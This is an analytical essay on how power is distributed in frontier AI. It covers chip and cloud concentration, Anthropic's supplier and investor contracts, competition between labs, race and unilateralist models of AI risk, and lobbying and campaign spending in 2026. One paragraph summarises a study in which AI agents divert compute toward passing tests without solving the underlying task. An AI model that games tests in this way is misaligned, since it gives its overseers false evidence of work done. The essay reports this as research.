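Chip design is the most concentrated layer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million sold worldwide. Google's TPU chips accounted for almost 4 million. Nvidia's and Google's shares alone bring the index to about 0.46, so the effective number of chip designers was a little over two.

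Nvidia's lead could shrink. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That was twice as much capacity as it shipped the quarter before, and more than half of all TPU capacity at the end of 2025. But if TPUs displace Nvidia's chips, much of the benefit will go to Google, which already owns more compute than anyone else.

### Deployers and users

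Deployers are far more numerous. Anthropic's share prospectus lists customers including Walmart, PayPal, SAP and Verizon, which otherwise have little in common. Yet many deployers get those models through the same few suppliers. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

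Cloud companies take a share of the money from AI models sold through their platforms. Anthropic reportedly gives them around half of its gross margin on these sales. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI a fifth of its revenue from hosting OpenAI's models, but it has paid no share since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. A hospital or shop may be able to choose among several models but still have to buy any of them from one of three cloud companies.

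Users are the most dispersed layer. OpenAI serves around a billion people, so counting each equally would give an effective number of a billion users. This highly pluralist result would not be evidence about control, because the index measures how evenly people hold something, not whether it gives them influence.

### Dispersed or cumulative?

In New Haven, Dahl tested whether the people who led in one resource also led in the others. A similar test for frontier AI is whether the companies that lead in one layer also lead in the others, though applying Dahl's test to companies is an inference from his work.

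| Company | Designs chips used at scale | Owns large data centres | Trains frontier models | Sells other labs' models | Owns part of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Has a less advanced lab | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Has a less advanced lab | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Only in small volumes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SpaceX | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
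| OpenAI | Planned | Very little | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | Very little | Yes | No | No |

Google is the clearest case of cumulative advantage, and it also has a stake in one of its lab's main rivals. Amazon and Microsoft are nearly as well placed, but their own labs appear to lag.

OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, began without data centres or chips, and both are now ahead of much richer companies in selling models. Epoch AI (2026) found that their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. Like New Haven's ex-plebes, who had votes but no wealth, they rose by using a single resource that the established leaders couldn't simply buy.

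The comparison also limits the case for optimism, because scattered resources prevent domination only while they are hard to convert into one another, and in frontier AI conversion is quick. Revenue from customers attracts investors, and revenue and investment both pay for compute, which helps to make the next model. A company with plenty of compute can also use it to acquire part of a successful lab. Frontier AI looks most like a group of very large companies with overlapping advantages, joined by two newcomers that are catching up fast and depend on several members of the group. This fits neither of Dahl's patterns perfectly.

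### Suppliers that are also investors

Anthropic's side of this dependence is unusually well documented because the company filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic owes the money only as the suppliers deliver.

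Some of the companies that Anthropic pays also finance it. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions. Amazon, an investor since 2023, has offered up to a further $15 billion, in instalments that depend on how much computing capacity the two companies bring into use. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes instead of cash. The notes carry interest of 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent if they are issued during a breach of the agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

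It would be easy to conclude that the suppliers control Anthropic. Whether they do depends on what each side would lose by walking away. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's total revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
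| Google (Alphabet) | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

SpaceX and Broadcom have good reason to keep Anthropic as a customer, whereas the three big cloud providers could lose its business without much damage to their sales. But Amazon values its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. Cutting off Anthropic's compute would destroy a large part of that investment, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. Amazon could still apply smaller pressures, such as slower deliveries or higher prices.

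Anthropic depends less on any one supplier because it runs its models on three families of chips, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia. But its long contracts let it end any of the three cloud agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, although it can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft never delivers. Because Anthropic must otherwise pay even if it leaves, it can't credibly threaten to take its business elsewhere.

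The deals with SpaceXAI are riskier because they are easier to cancel. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from a direct competitor. From early 2027, once the initial periods end, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. One of the data centres, Colossus 1 in Memphis, has about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. A rival lab's parent could therefore take away a large amount of computing power in three months, but it would lose a customer paying about $3 billion a month.

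Outsiders can see only some of the ties between these companies. Cape Fear Advisors identified eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that both parties named only four of them in their filings. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to Anthropic as "a private company". OpenAI had made no comparable public filing, so most of what outsiders know about its contracts comes from its suppliers.

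### Labs that want their own hardware

Cloud providers would have less computing capacity to withhold from AI labs if the labs owned their data centres. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has long used mostly data centres owned by itself or its parent. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it is developing data-centre infrastructure "to help reduce our dependence" on cloud providers. Anthropic also plans to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. OpenAI has ordered a custom chip from Broadcom.

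"Own" is again a loose term, because Anthropic's plan relies on long leases, outside partners who provide the buildings and power, and specialist firms that run the sites. Broadcom finances some of the equipment, and Google designs the TPUs and is one of the companies supplying the extra capacity. Cloud providers would have less control over Anthropic's prices and delivery dates, but Anthropic would take on new obligations to chip suppliers and landlords. This may still leave it better off, since several suppliers who each control one part have less power over it than one who controls everything.

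The labs also spend far less than the largest technology companies. Klein puts investment by six of those companies at a yearly rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year in total on compute and infrastructure, much of it on rent.

### From a share to power

In Dahl's terms, all of these shares are bases of power. How much power they give depends on what their holders can use them to get others to do, and on which issues.

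Amazon's and Google's funding of Anthropic depends on capacity and revenue, so it rewards the company for growing quickly and buying more compute. The public terms don't indicate that either investor can decide how Claude answers a question or when Anthropic delays a risky model, though Anthropic redacted parts of the contracts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that its "strategic business partners" mainly hold non-voting shares. A trust and the founders hold voting control. The contracts cap Amazon's stake at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent, but each investor can waive its own cap, so the lack of votes restrains them more than the caps do.

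Pressure to grow could affect safety even if nobody gives instructions about it. A lab that must reach a revenue target to unlock billions of dollars has a reason to release a model sooner. This is an inference from the investment terms, and nobody has shown that such pressure has changed a release. Measuring the investors' power as Dahl proposed would require knowing what Anthropic would have done without their money.

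Companies with equal shares of compute would not necessarily have equal power, and a company with a small share can still be powerful. Epoch AI notes that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Once a company has enough compute to build a dangerous system, a competitor having twice as much makes little difference to everyone else.

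### Access without a say

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives reasons to doubt the claim, often made by AI companies, that wide access to their models spreads power. He discusses an arrangement in which people use a model through an interface the developer controls, without receiving a copy. He acknowledges the obvious criticism that this centralises power in the developer's hands, but argues that giving everyone the technology would not distribute that power to them.

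Shevlane borrows a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld between a freedom to do something and a power over what others may do. For example, a motorist is free to drive down a street, while a city council has the power to close it to traffic. People who receive an AI model with no restrictions gain the motorist's kind of freedom but not the council's power to set rules for other users.

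He therefore distinguishes two meanings of "democratisation". The first is that many people can use a technology. The second, which is closer to the word's political meaning, is that users can collectively influence how developers design and deploy it. The two can conflict. If a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone who dislikes the developer's rules can escape them by using an open-weight copy, so no community can enforce a common rule through the developer.

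People who use a model through an interface have even less control, because the developer can withdraw their freedom to use it. When OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models this way in 2020, it sorted uses into those it generally considered safe, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case. It could monitor customers' use, block them and change the rules. In its guidance, OpenAI discouraged deployers from building open-ended chatbots, though it would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. In 2022 it launched its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons for both decisions, but the deployers had no vote on either.

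Shevlane also argues that access to a technology often helps people who are already powerful. If modern handcuffs became available to everyone, the power to make arrests would not spread, because only the police have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee cannot simply start monitoring the boss with an AI surveillance system.

This holds less generally than the point about freedoms and powers, and Shevlane calls the matter complex. Dahl's account of the cheap musket in America is a counterexample, since a farmer needed no official position to benefit from owning one. Some uses of AI are similar. A tenant can ask a chatbot to explain a lease or draft a complaint, which narrows the landlord's advantage in legal knowledge. Other uses of AI require something that access to a model does not provide, such as authority over staff, a large store of personal data or the money to run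 thousands of copies at once.

Shevlane sees only one remedy for developers' power to set common rules, which is to place their control within a wider system of governance. Governments could decide which capabilities developers may offer and to whom, or independent civil-society bodies could set the standards. Either would give people outside the company some influence over how everyone uses a model, which they would not get from having separate accounts, even a billion of them.

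## Whether rival AI developers check one another

Users have no vote on what a developer does, but they can cancel their accounts and go to a rival. This option, called exit, is the simplest way competition might restrain an AI lab. Competitors can also expose one another's faults, and customers may not have to accept a lab's harsh terms. Pluralists would expect all of this to help, since Dahl thought ordinary citizens did best when leaders disagreed and had to look for support.

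Each of these checks affects some kinds of conduct and barely touches others. The division below is an inference from how markets ordinarily work.

| Check | What it disciplines | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leave | Price, reliability, faults that customers notice | Harm to people who aren't customers |
| Competitors expose faults | False claims, security holes, hidden restrictions | Faults that all the labs share |
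| No lab can impose terms alone | High fees, exclusion, arbitrary rules | Practices that suit every lab, such as speed |

### What customers can discipline

The best evidence that rival AI developers check one another concerns price. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that the price of using language models fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices of the cheapest models halved every 1.1 years, and from about May 2024 competition drove the decline more than better technology did. The market also became less concentrated, as Du's Herfindahl figures imply that the effective number of sellers rose from about 2.2 to 4.8 in three years.

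The most advanced models are an exception, as their prices showed no steady decline. Models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, uses an economic model to suggest why. When a cheap open-weight competitor arrives, users with simple tasks switch to it and users with valuable tasks stay, so the established company needs to cut prices only for users in between. Competition therefore restrains a leading lab least where its model is furthest ahead.

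Customers do switch between models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found frequent turnover among the leading models and estimated that a 10 per cent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 per cent. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the online marketplace OpenRouter, found that models priced 10 per cent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But it compared different models, and cheaper models are often worse, so it probably understates the effect of a price cut.

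OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models, which makes switching easy. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of its traffic in mid-2025. By July 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the closed models of the four leading American labs handled 23 per cent. This is a large shift for a single year, though the two figures don't cover quite the same companies and the labs' traffic was still growing in absolute terms.

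Few businesses can switch models as easily as OpenRouter's customers. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate their use on one model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that as models get cheaper, lock-in moves to the memory and software around them. An assistant that has stored two years of a company's records may be harder to replace than the model it runs on. Still, open-weight models can hold prices down even if few customers leave, as long as developers believe that more would leave if prices rose.

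Customers also care about some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled one developer that supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. Competition generally led the deployers to spend more on preventing such mistakes than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer could spend too little, because its safety work helped every deployer but it recovered only part of the benefit in fees. Tsoy left catastrophic risks out of the model.

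The model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) includes a risk that everyone shares. A firm's AI agents may divert computing power from useful work to something else, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. This makes useful AI work scarcer and more valuable, which gives the agents some reason to return to it. But diversion also raises the chance of an economy-wide loss, and each investor in AI capacity treats that chance as unaffected by their own investment. Investors may therefore build too much overall, although in a version with two industries the market builds too little in one.

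People outside the market have even less protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harm to third parties as a typical market failure. It adds that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one, so competition can discourage the caution that outsiders need.

### Exposing faults and refusing terms

A lab has a reason to look for a competitor's faults, because it may gain when customers learn of them. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks on its own (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The model was about as capable at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. The warning was useful, but anyone could already download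 Zhipu's model.

Criticism from users can also check a developer. Konwinski recounts how Anthropic adopted a policy that could quietly worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. The researchers had a specific complaint about one company. If every lab had adopted the same policy, or if all of them had tested too little before release, no lab would have gained much by drawing attention to it.

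Dahl's measure of power also applies to harsh terms. If a customer could get the same service from three other labs, one lab's refusal hardly changes what the customer can do, so that lab has almost no power over the customer in this matter. Unfortunately, a lab that refuses on principle to build a tool for mass surveillance also can't prevent one if a competitor will build it.

### Leaving for a Chinese model

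The joint report, which the committees' two Republican chairs published on 20 November 2026, provides a good test of exit. They investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives many of the details. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

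This is encouraging if the aim is to check the leading American labs. The chairs accept that companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with American ones. The models were also easy to drop in most cases. DoorDash said it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but would need six months to replace one that was part of a larger system. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the supplier changes the terms for later versions.

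The chairs see a security risk in the same facts. They argue that Chinese developers answer to Beijing, survive heavy losses with state support, and copied some of their capabilities from American models through fraudulent accounts. They expect the terms to get worse once customers depend on the models. Some new licences already require big companies to negotiate separately with the developer, and Beijing has reportedly considered withholding its best models from foreign users. The chairs also warn that someone with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model.

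The committees compare this to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace. DoorDash's answers fit that comparison poorly, because the company could drop most of its models quickly. The committees also say running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

Hidden origins are a more serious worry, because customers can't leave a supplier they don't know they have. A customised model keeps much of the original's training and behaviour, and its seller need not disclose where it came from. Anysphere built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the original model. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery,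 who expects companies to ignore security in pursuit of lower initial costs.

Both readings can be right because they concern different people. Chinese models limit what American labs can charge DoorDash, but a hacker can use the same models to attack a hospital. And when a customer switches from an American lab to a Chinese one, some of the American lab's power passes to a company that American voters have even less influence over.

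### More labs, more chances of a mistake

Suppose several labs each have a model that would do great harm if its weights got out. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish them, and a single release is enough. If n labs decide independently and each errs with probability p, the chance that at least one publishes is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

That is 5 per cent for one lab, 23 per cent for five and 64 per cent for twenty.

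*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gave this problem its name. In the paper's model, everyone wants the common good and takes an action only if they honestly estimate that it would help. The estimates are right on average but vary, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. If the action's harm equals one standard deviation of the errors in these estimates, a single person would go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia before Thomas Austin, a landowner who wanted something to hunt, imported a dozen or two in 1859.

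People who know about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it by acting only when their estimate of the benefit exceeds a threshold well above zero, which Bostrom and colleagues calculated. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* puts more weight on this point and argues that the curse does not afflict every group of agents. But a commercial lab keeps the profits from a release and bears only part of the harm, so it has reason to use a lower threshold than the one Bostrom and colleagues calculated.

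Acting alone can also be good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not clearly support their advice to conform. An employee who reveals a danger a lab has hidden is also acting alone.

The formula's result depends heavily on the labs making mistakes independently. If all twenty labs relied on the same faulty test and always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would stay at 5 per cent. Real labs are somewhere between full independence and always making the same mistake.

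The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If five labs must all agree to a delay and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will refuse. More labs therefore make a harmful release more likely and joint restraint harder.

### Racing to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, dropped the assumption that everyone wants the common good. Their model has n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

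A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know. If they know nobody's capability, including their own, it is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. The percentages below come from the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

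| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. With five teams, each is less likely to win, so it risks less by cutting its own precautions, and close competitors are more likely. Knowing rivals' capabilities also raises the risk, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. At e = 1, a leader whose capability is 0.3 above the next team's chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

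There are exceptions when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, although merging also concentrates control.

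*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and keep adjusting their speed, unlike models in which teams choose a safety level only once. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and it becomes more likely as capability moves further ahead of safety. The companies race if the danger is low. If it is high, mutual restraint can last but all-out racing cannot, and at levels in between, either can happen. Secrecy increases the danger in this model because a company that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Real labs watch and respond to one another, so this model is probably a better guide to the effect of information than those with a one-time choice, but it covers only two companies.

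*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a catastrophe shared by all the players cancels out of each player's decision, so making the catastrophe worse would not deter anyone. Its disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh depends partly on whether a lab believes that holding back lowers the danger or only lets someone else take the dangerous step first.

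Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a lab accepts it. In an example with three labs, a lab acting alone would accept the delay only if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If one rule slowed all three, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. The calculated probability of catastrophe was 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

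Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts. Gan also assumed that extra labs add hazard only if they change the pace. If each lab instead brings its own hazard, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five.

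In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and those who fell behind tended to take more risks. A company with a board and lawyers may behave differently from a player in a game. But if the result also holds for companies, a lab that is falling behind deserves more attention than its market share alone would justify.

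### When several checks fail together

Involving several organisations can also make AI safer, provided each can stop a mistake the others miss. Suppose five reviewers examine a model and any one of them can block its release. Each misses a dangerous fault 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it in about 0.03 per cent of cases (0.2⁵).

Most of that protection disappears when the reviewers' failures share a cause. Suppose that in 10 per cent of cases none of the five can detect the fault, perhaps because they all use the same test. Each reviewer may still miss only 20 per cent of faults overall, but all five fail together in about 10 per cent of cases, more than 300 times as often as if they failed independently. Even if shared blind spots affect only 1 per cent of cases, all five still fail together in about 1 per cent.

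Shared causes can be hard to see. Five companies could check their software with five differently named tools that were all built on the same open-weight model. Composer 2, for example, was built on an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The labs also share some cloud providers and investors, and they have much the same reasons to release quickly.

Whether one more lab makes the world safer depends largely on whether it can stop the others. A rival normally can't block another lab's release, so it adds an organisation that could make the fatal mistake without adding one that could prevent it. A rival's warning prevents harm only if the other lab listens or someone with authority, such as a regulator, acts on it in time.

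### Who should have access

Supporters of wide access think it produces more and better checks. Konwinski argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as it did in medicine and aviation. If AI is as dangerous as the labs believe, he
 argues, more of the best researchers should be able to study it. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, add that a few closed companies would become single points of failure for the many products that depend on them.

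In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings about capabilities as soon as it had them, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. But this result requires complete and immediate publication, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would receive the findings too.

The case against wide access is that it gives attackers the same tools as everyone else, and nobody can take those tools back. Asawa and Gonzalez accept that nobody can currently enforce safeguards on an open-weight model after its release. They reject the idea that the only options are unrestricted release and trust in a few labs, and want public-interest institutions in between.

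Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how much harm a single user could do with a given model compared with what defenders and researchers would gain from it. It is also about whether outside researchers find dangerous faults that the labs miss, and whether anyone can still fix those faults once the weights are public.

Keeping a model closed may delay rivals without giving its developer lasting control. The gap between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model was about five months. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years.

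How much that time helps depends on the danger. Five months may be enough to repair the most important software before attackers get a capable hacking model. It would help much less against a model that could guide someone through making a new pathogen, because vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare than software patches. A model that can do neither needs no such delay, and the case for wide access to it is strong.

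## How interest groups compete over AI policy

Someone with legal authority needs to step in to address many of the dangers that rival labs cannot check, and how officials use that authority depends partly on who pressures them. Pluralists expected the pressure to come from many sides. American politics in 2025 and 2026 is a test of that expectation, because technology companies, unions, state officials and small towns all fought over AI at the same time.

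### Who gets organised

David Truman, who thought that overlapping memberships softened conflict, argued in *The Governmental Process* that interest groups form when something disturbs people's accustomed relations with others, such as a new technology or a fall in prices. Their success then disturbs their opponents, who organise in turn, so groups tend to form in waves. Truman thought that even unorganised interests, which he called potential groups, had some influence, because officials would avoid provoking people who might organise later.

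The economist Mancur Olson attacked this theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to the people it would help, and a campaign for it costs $50 million. If five firms would gain $200 million each, any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still gain $150 million. If a billion users would gain $1 each, the total benefit is the same, and five cents from every user would cover the cost. But one user's five cents makes no noticeable difference, and that user will get the dollar anyway if enough others pay. Each user therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay, and the campaign may never start.

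The five firms have a milder version of the same problem, since each would like another to pay. But unlike a billion strangers, they can see who has not contributed and bargain over it. Olson thought large groups overcame the problem mainly by compulsion, as when a union makes membership a condition of a job, or by offering members something outsiders cannot get. The American Medical Association, for example, gave its members journals and help with malpractice suits.

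Olson's argument, taken literally, predicts fewer environmental and consumer groups than the United States has. The political scientist Jack Walker found in 1983 that most citizen groups had started with money from foundations, wealthy individuals or other patrons. A patron who cares enough to pay the whole bill is in the same position as one of the five firms. Such a patron makes it possible to organise people around a widely shared interest, but also gains a good deal of control over what the organisation asks for.

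### Why governments favour business

Charles Lindblom, Dahl's co-author, thought business would have an advantage even if every other group were equally well organised. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he pointed out that executives in a market economy make decisions of great public importance, such as where to build and how many people to hire. A government can forbid a factory but cannot order a company to build one. Voters blame officials when jobs disappear, so officials try to give companies reasons to invest, even when no lobbyist asks them to. Lindblom later added that the punishment for an unwelcome policy is automatic, because companies that expect lower profits invest less, whether or not anyone means it as a threat.

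Dahl had come to a similar view by 1976. In a new preface to their joint book that year, he and Lindblom admitted that they had been wrong to treat business as an ordinary interest group with more power than most, and called its role "qualitatively different from that of any interest group". This weakens the pluralist argument about bargaining between groups, because business can hurt the other side simply by doing nothing.

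Lindblom's argument can overstate the power of business. The political scientist David Vogel replied in 1987 that American business had lost a long series of fights over pollution and consumer safety between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. This power must therefore vary over time, and Vogel thought it was greatest when people worried about the economy. It should also depend on whether a company can easily wait or go elsewhere. A data-centre builder can often choose another county, but a lab in a close race with competitors loses a lot by postponing its investment.

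### Whose wishes become policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure who influences US national policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

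The table gives their estimates of how strongly each group's preferences predict adoption. Every measure runs from 0 to 1.

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Middle-income opinion predicted policy fairly well by itself, but added almost nothing to the prediction after accounting for affluent opinion and interest groups' positions. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when a fifth of affluent people favoured it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four-fifths did. Business groups' positions predicted policy nearly twice as strongly as those of mass-membership groups such as unions.

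The main statistical objection is that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things. Their preferences correlated at 0.78, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion the government followed. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that this method could produce an estimate of almost no influence for average citizens even if they had a fair amount. Peter Enns (2015) argued that policy could match middle-income preferences anyway, because the changes that affluent people liked best were mostly the ones that everyone liked best.

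Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) counted how often each group got its way. Majorities of middle-income and affluent people disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions, and the affluent won on 53 per cent of those. Gilens and Page replied that such a count leaves out how strongly each side felt and how far apart the two were.

The near-zero estimate for middle-income citizens is therefore much less reliable than the evidence that affluent people and organised groups have influence. The three measures together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The 90th percentile was a household income of about $146,000 in 2012, which is closer to the combined income of two late-career teachers than to the incomes of the investors who finance AI campaigns.

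### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose it. In the Senate, the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter. She abandoned the deal less than a day later, according to *Who really won the moratorium fight?* in Transformer, a newsletter on AI politics. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

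Later events closely fit Truman's waves. In August 2025, OpenAI's president and several investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a rival network, Public First, started some months later to counter it. Public First wants stricter safety rules, and much of its money comes from Anthropic and its staff.

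Supporters of overriding state laws also had other options. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The same month, according to Transformer, New York's governor gutted the RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier developers that technology companies had lobbied against. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) notes that Colorado replaced its own AI Act in May 2026, but also that Congress has still not overridden the states. A wide coalition could stop a national law overriding the states, but it had more trouble keeping each state law from being weakened.

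Lobbying is cheap for companies of this size. From July to September 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on it, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Nvidia had tripled its spending in three months, and Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record. These totals do not show what each company asked for, and Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes wanted opposite things.

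### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs in federal filings up to 6 November 2026. Groups that wanted tighter rules spent $44.4 million, and their opponents spent $27.9 million. The table is based on her account of the main networks.

| Network | Main sources of money | Aim | General-election record |
|---|---|---|---|
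| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | One light national law | Lost all three races that Gage counts as competitive |
| Public First | Anthropic and its staff | Binding safety rules, backed by both parties | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' and professors' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI-industry money a liability for candidates | All 11 targets lost |

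Other totals differ because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million. That figure covers money given as well as money spent, and it combines Anthropic's donations with those of its opponents. The Center argues that such sums drown out ordinary people. That may well be true, but the combined total hides the conflict between the two sides.

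The side that wanted regulation spent about 60 per cent more than the other side, although Olson's reasoning suggests that the industry should easily outspend everyone else. The donors help explain this result. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, although Sledge notes that the company barred the use of its gifts on elections. Anthropic is a patron of the kind Walker described. It may sincerely want the public to be safe, but the public did not choose which rules Public First would support.

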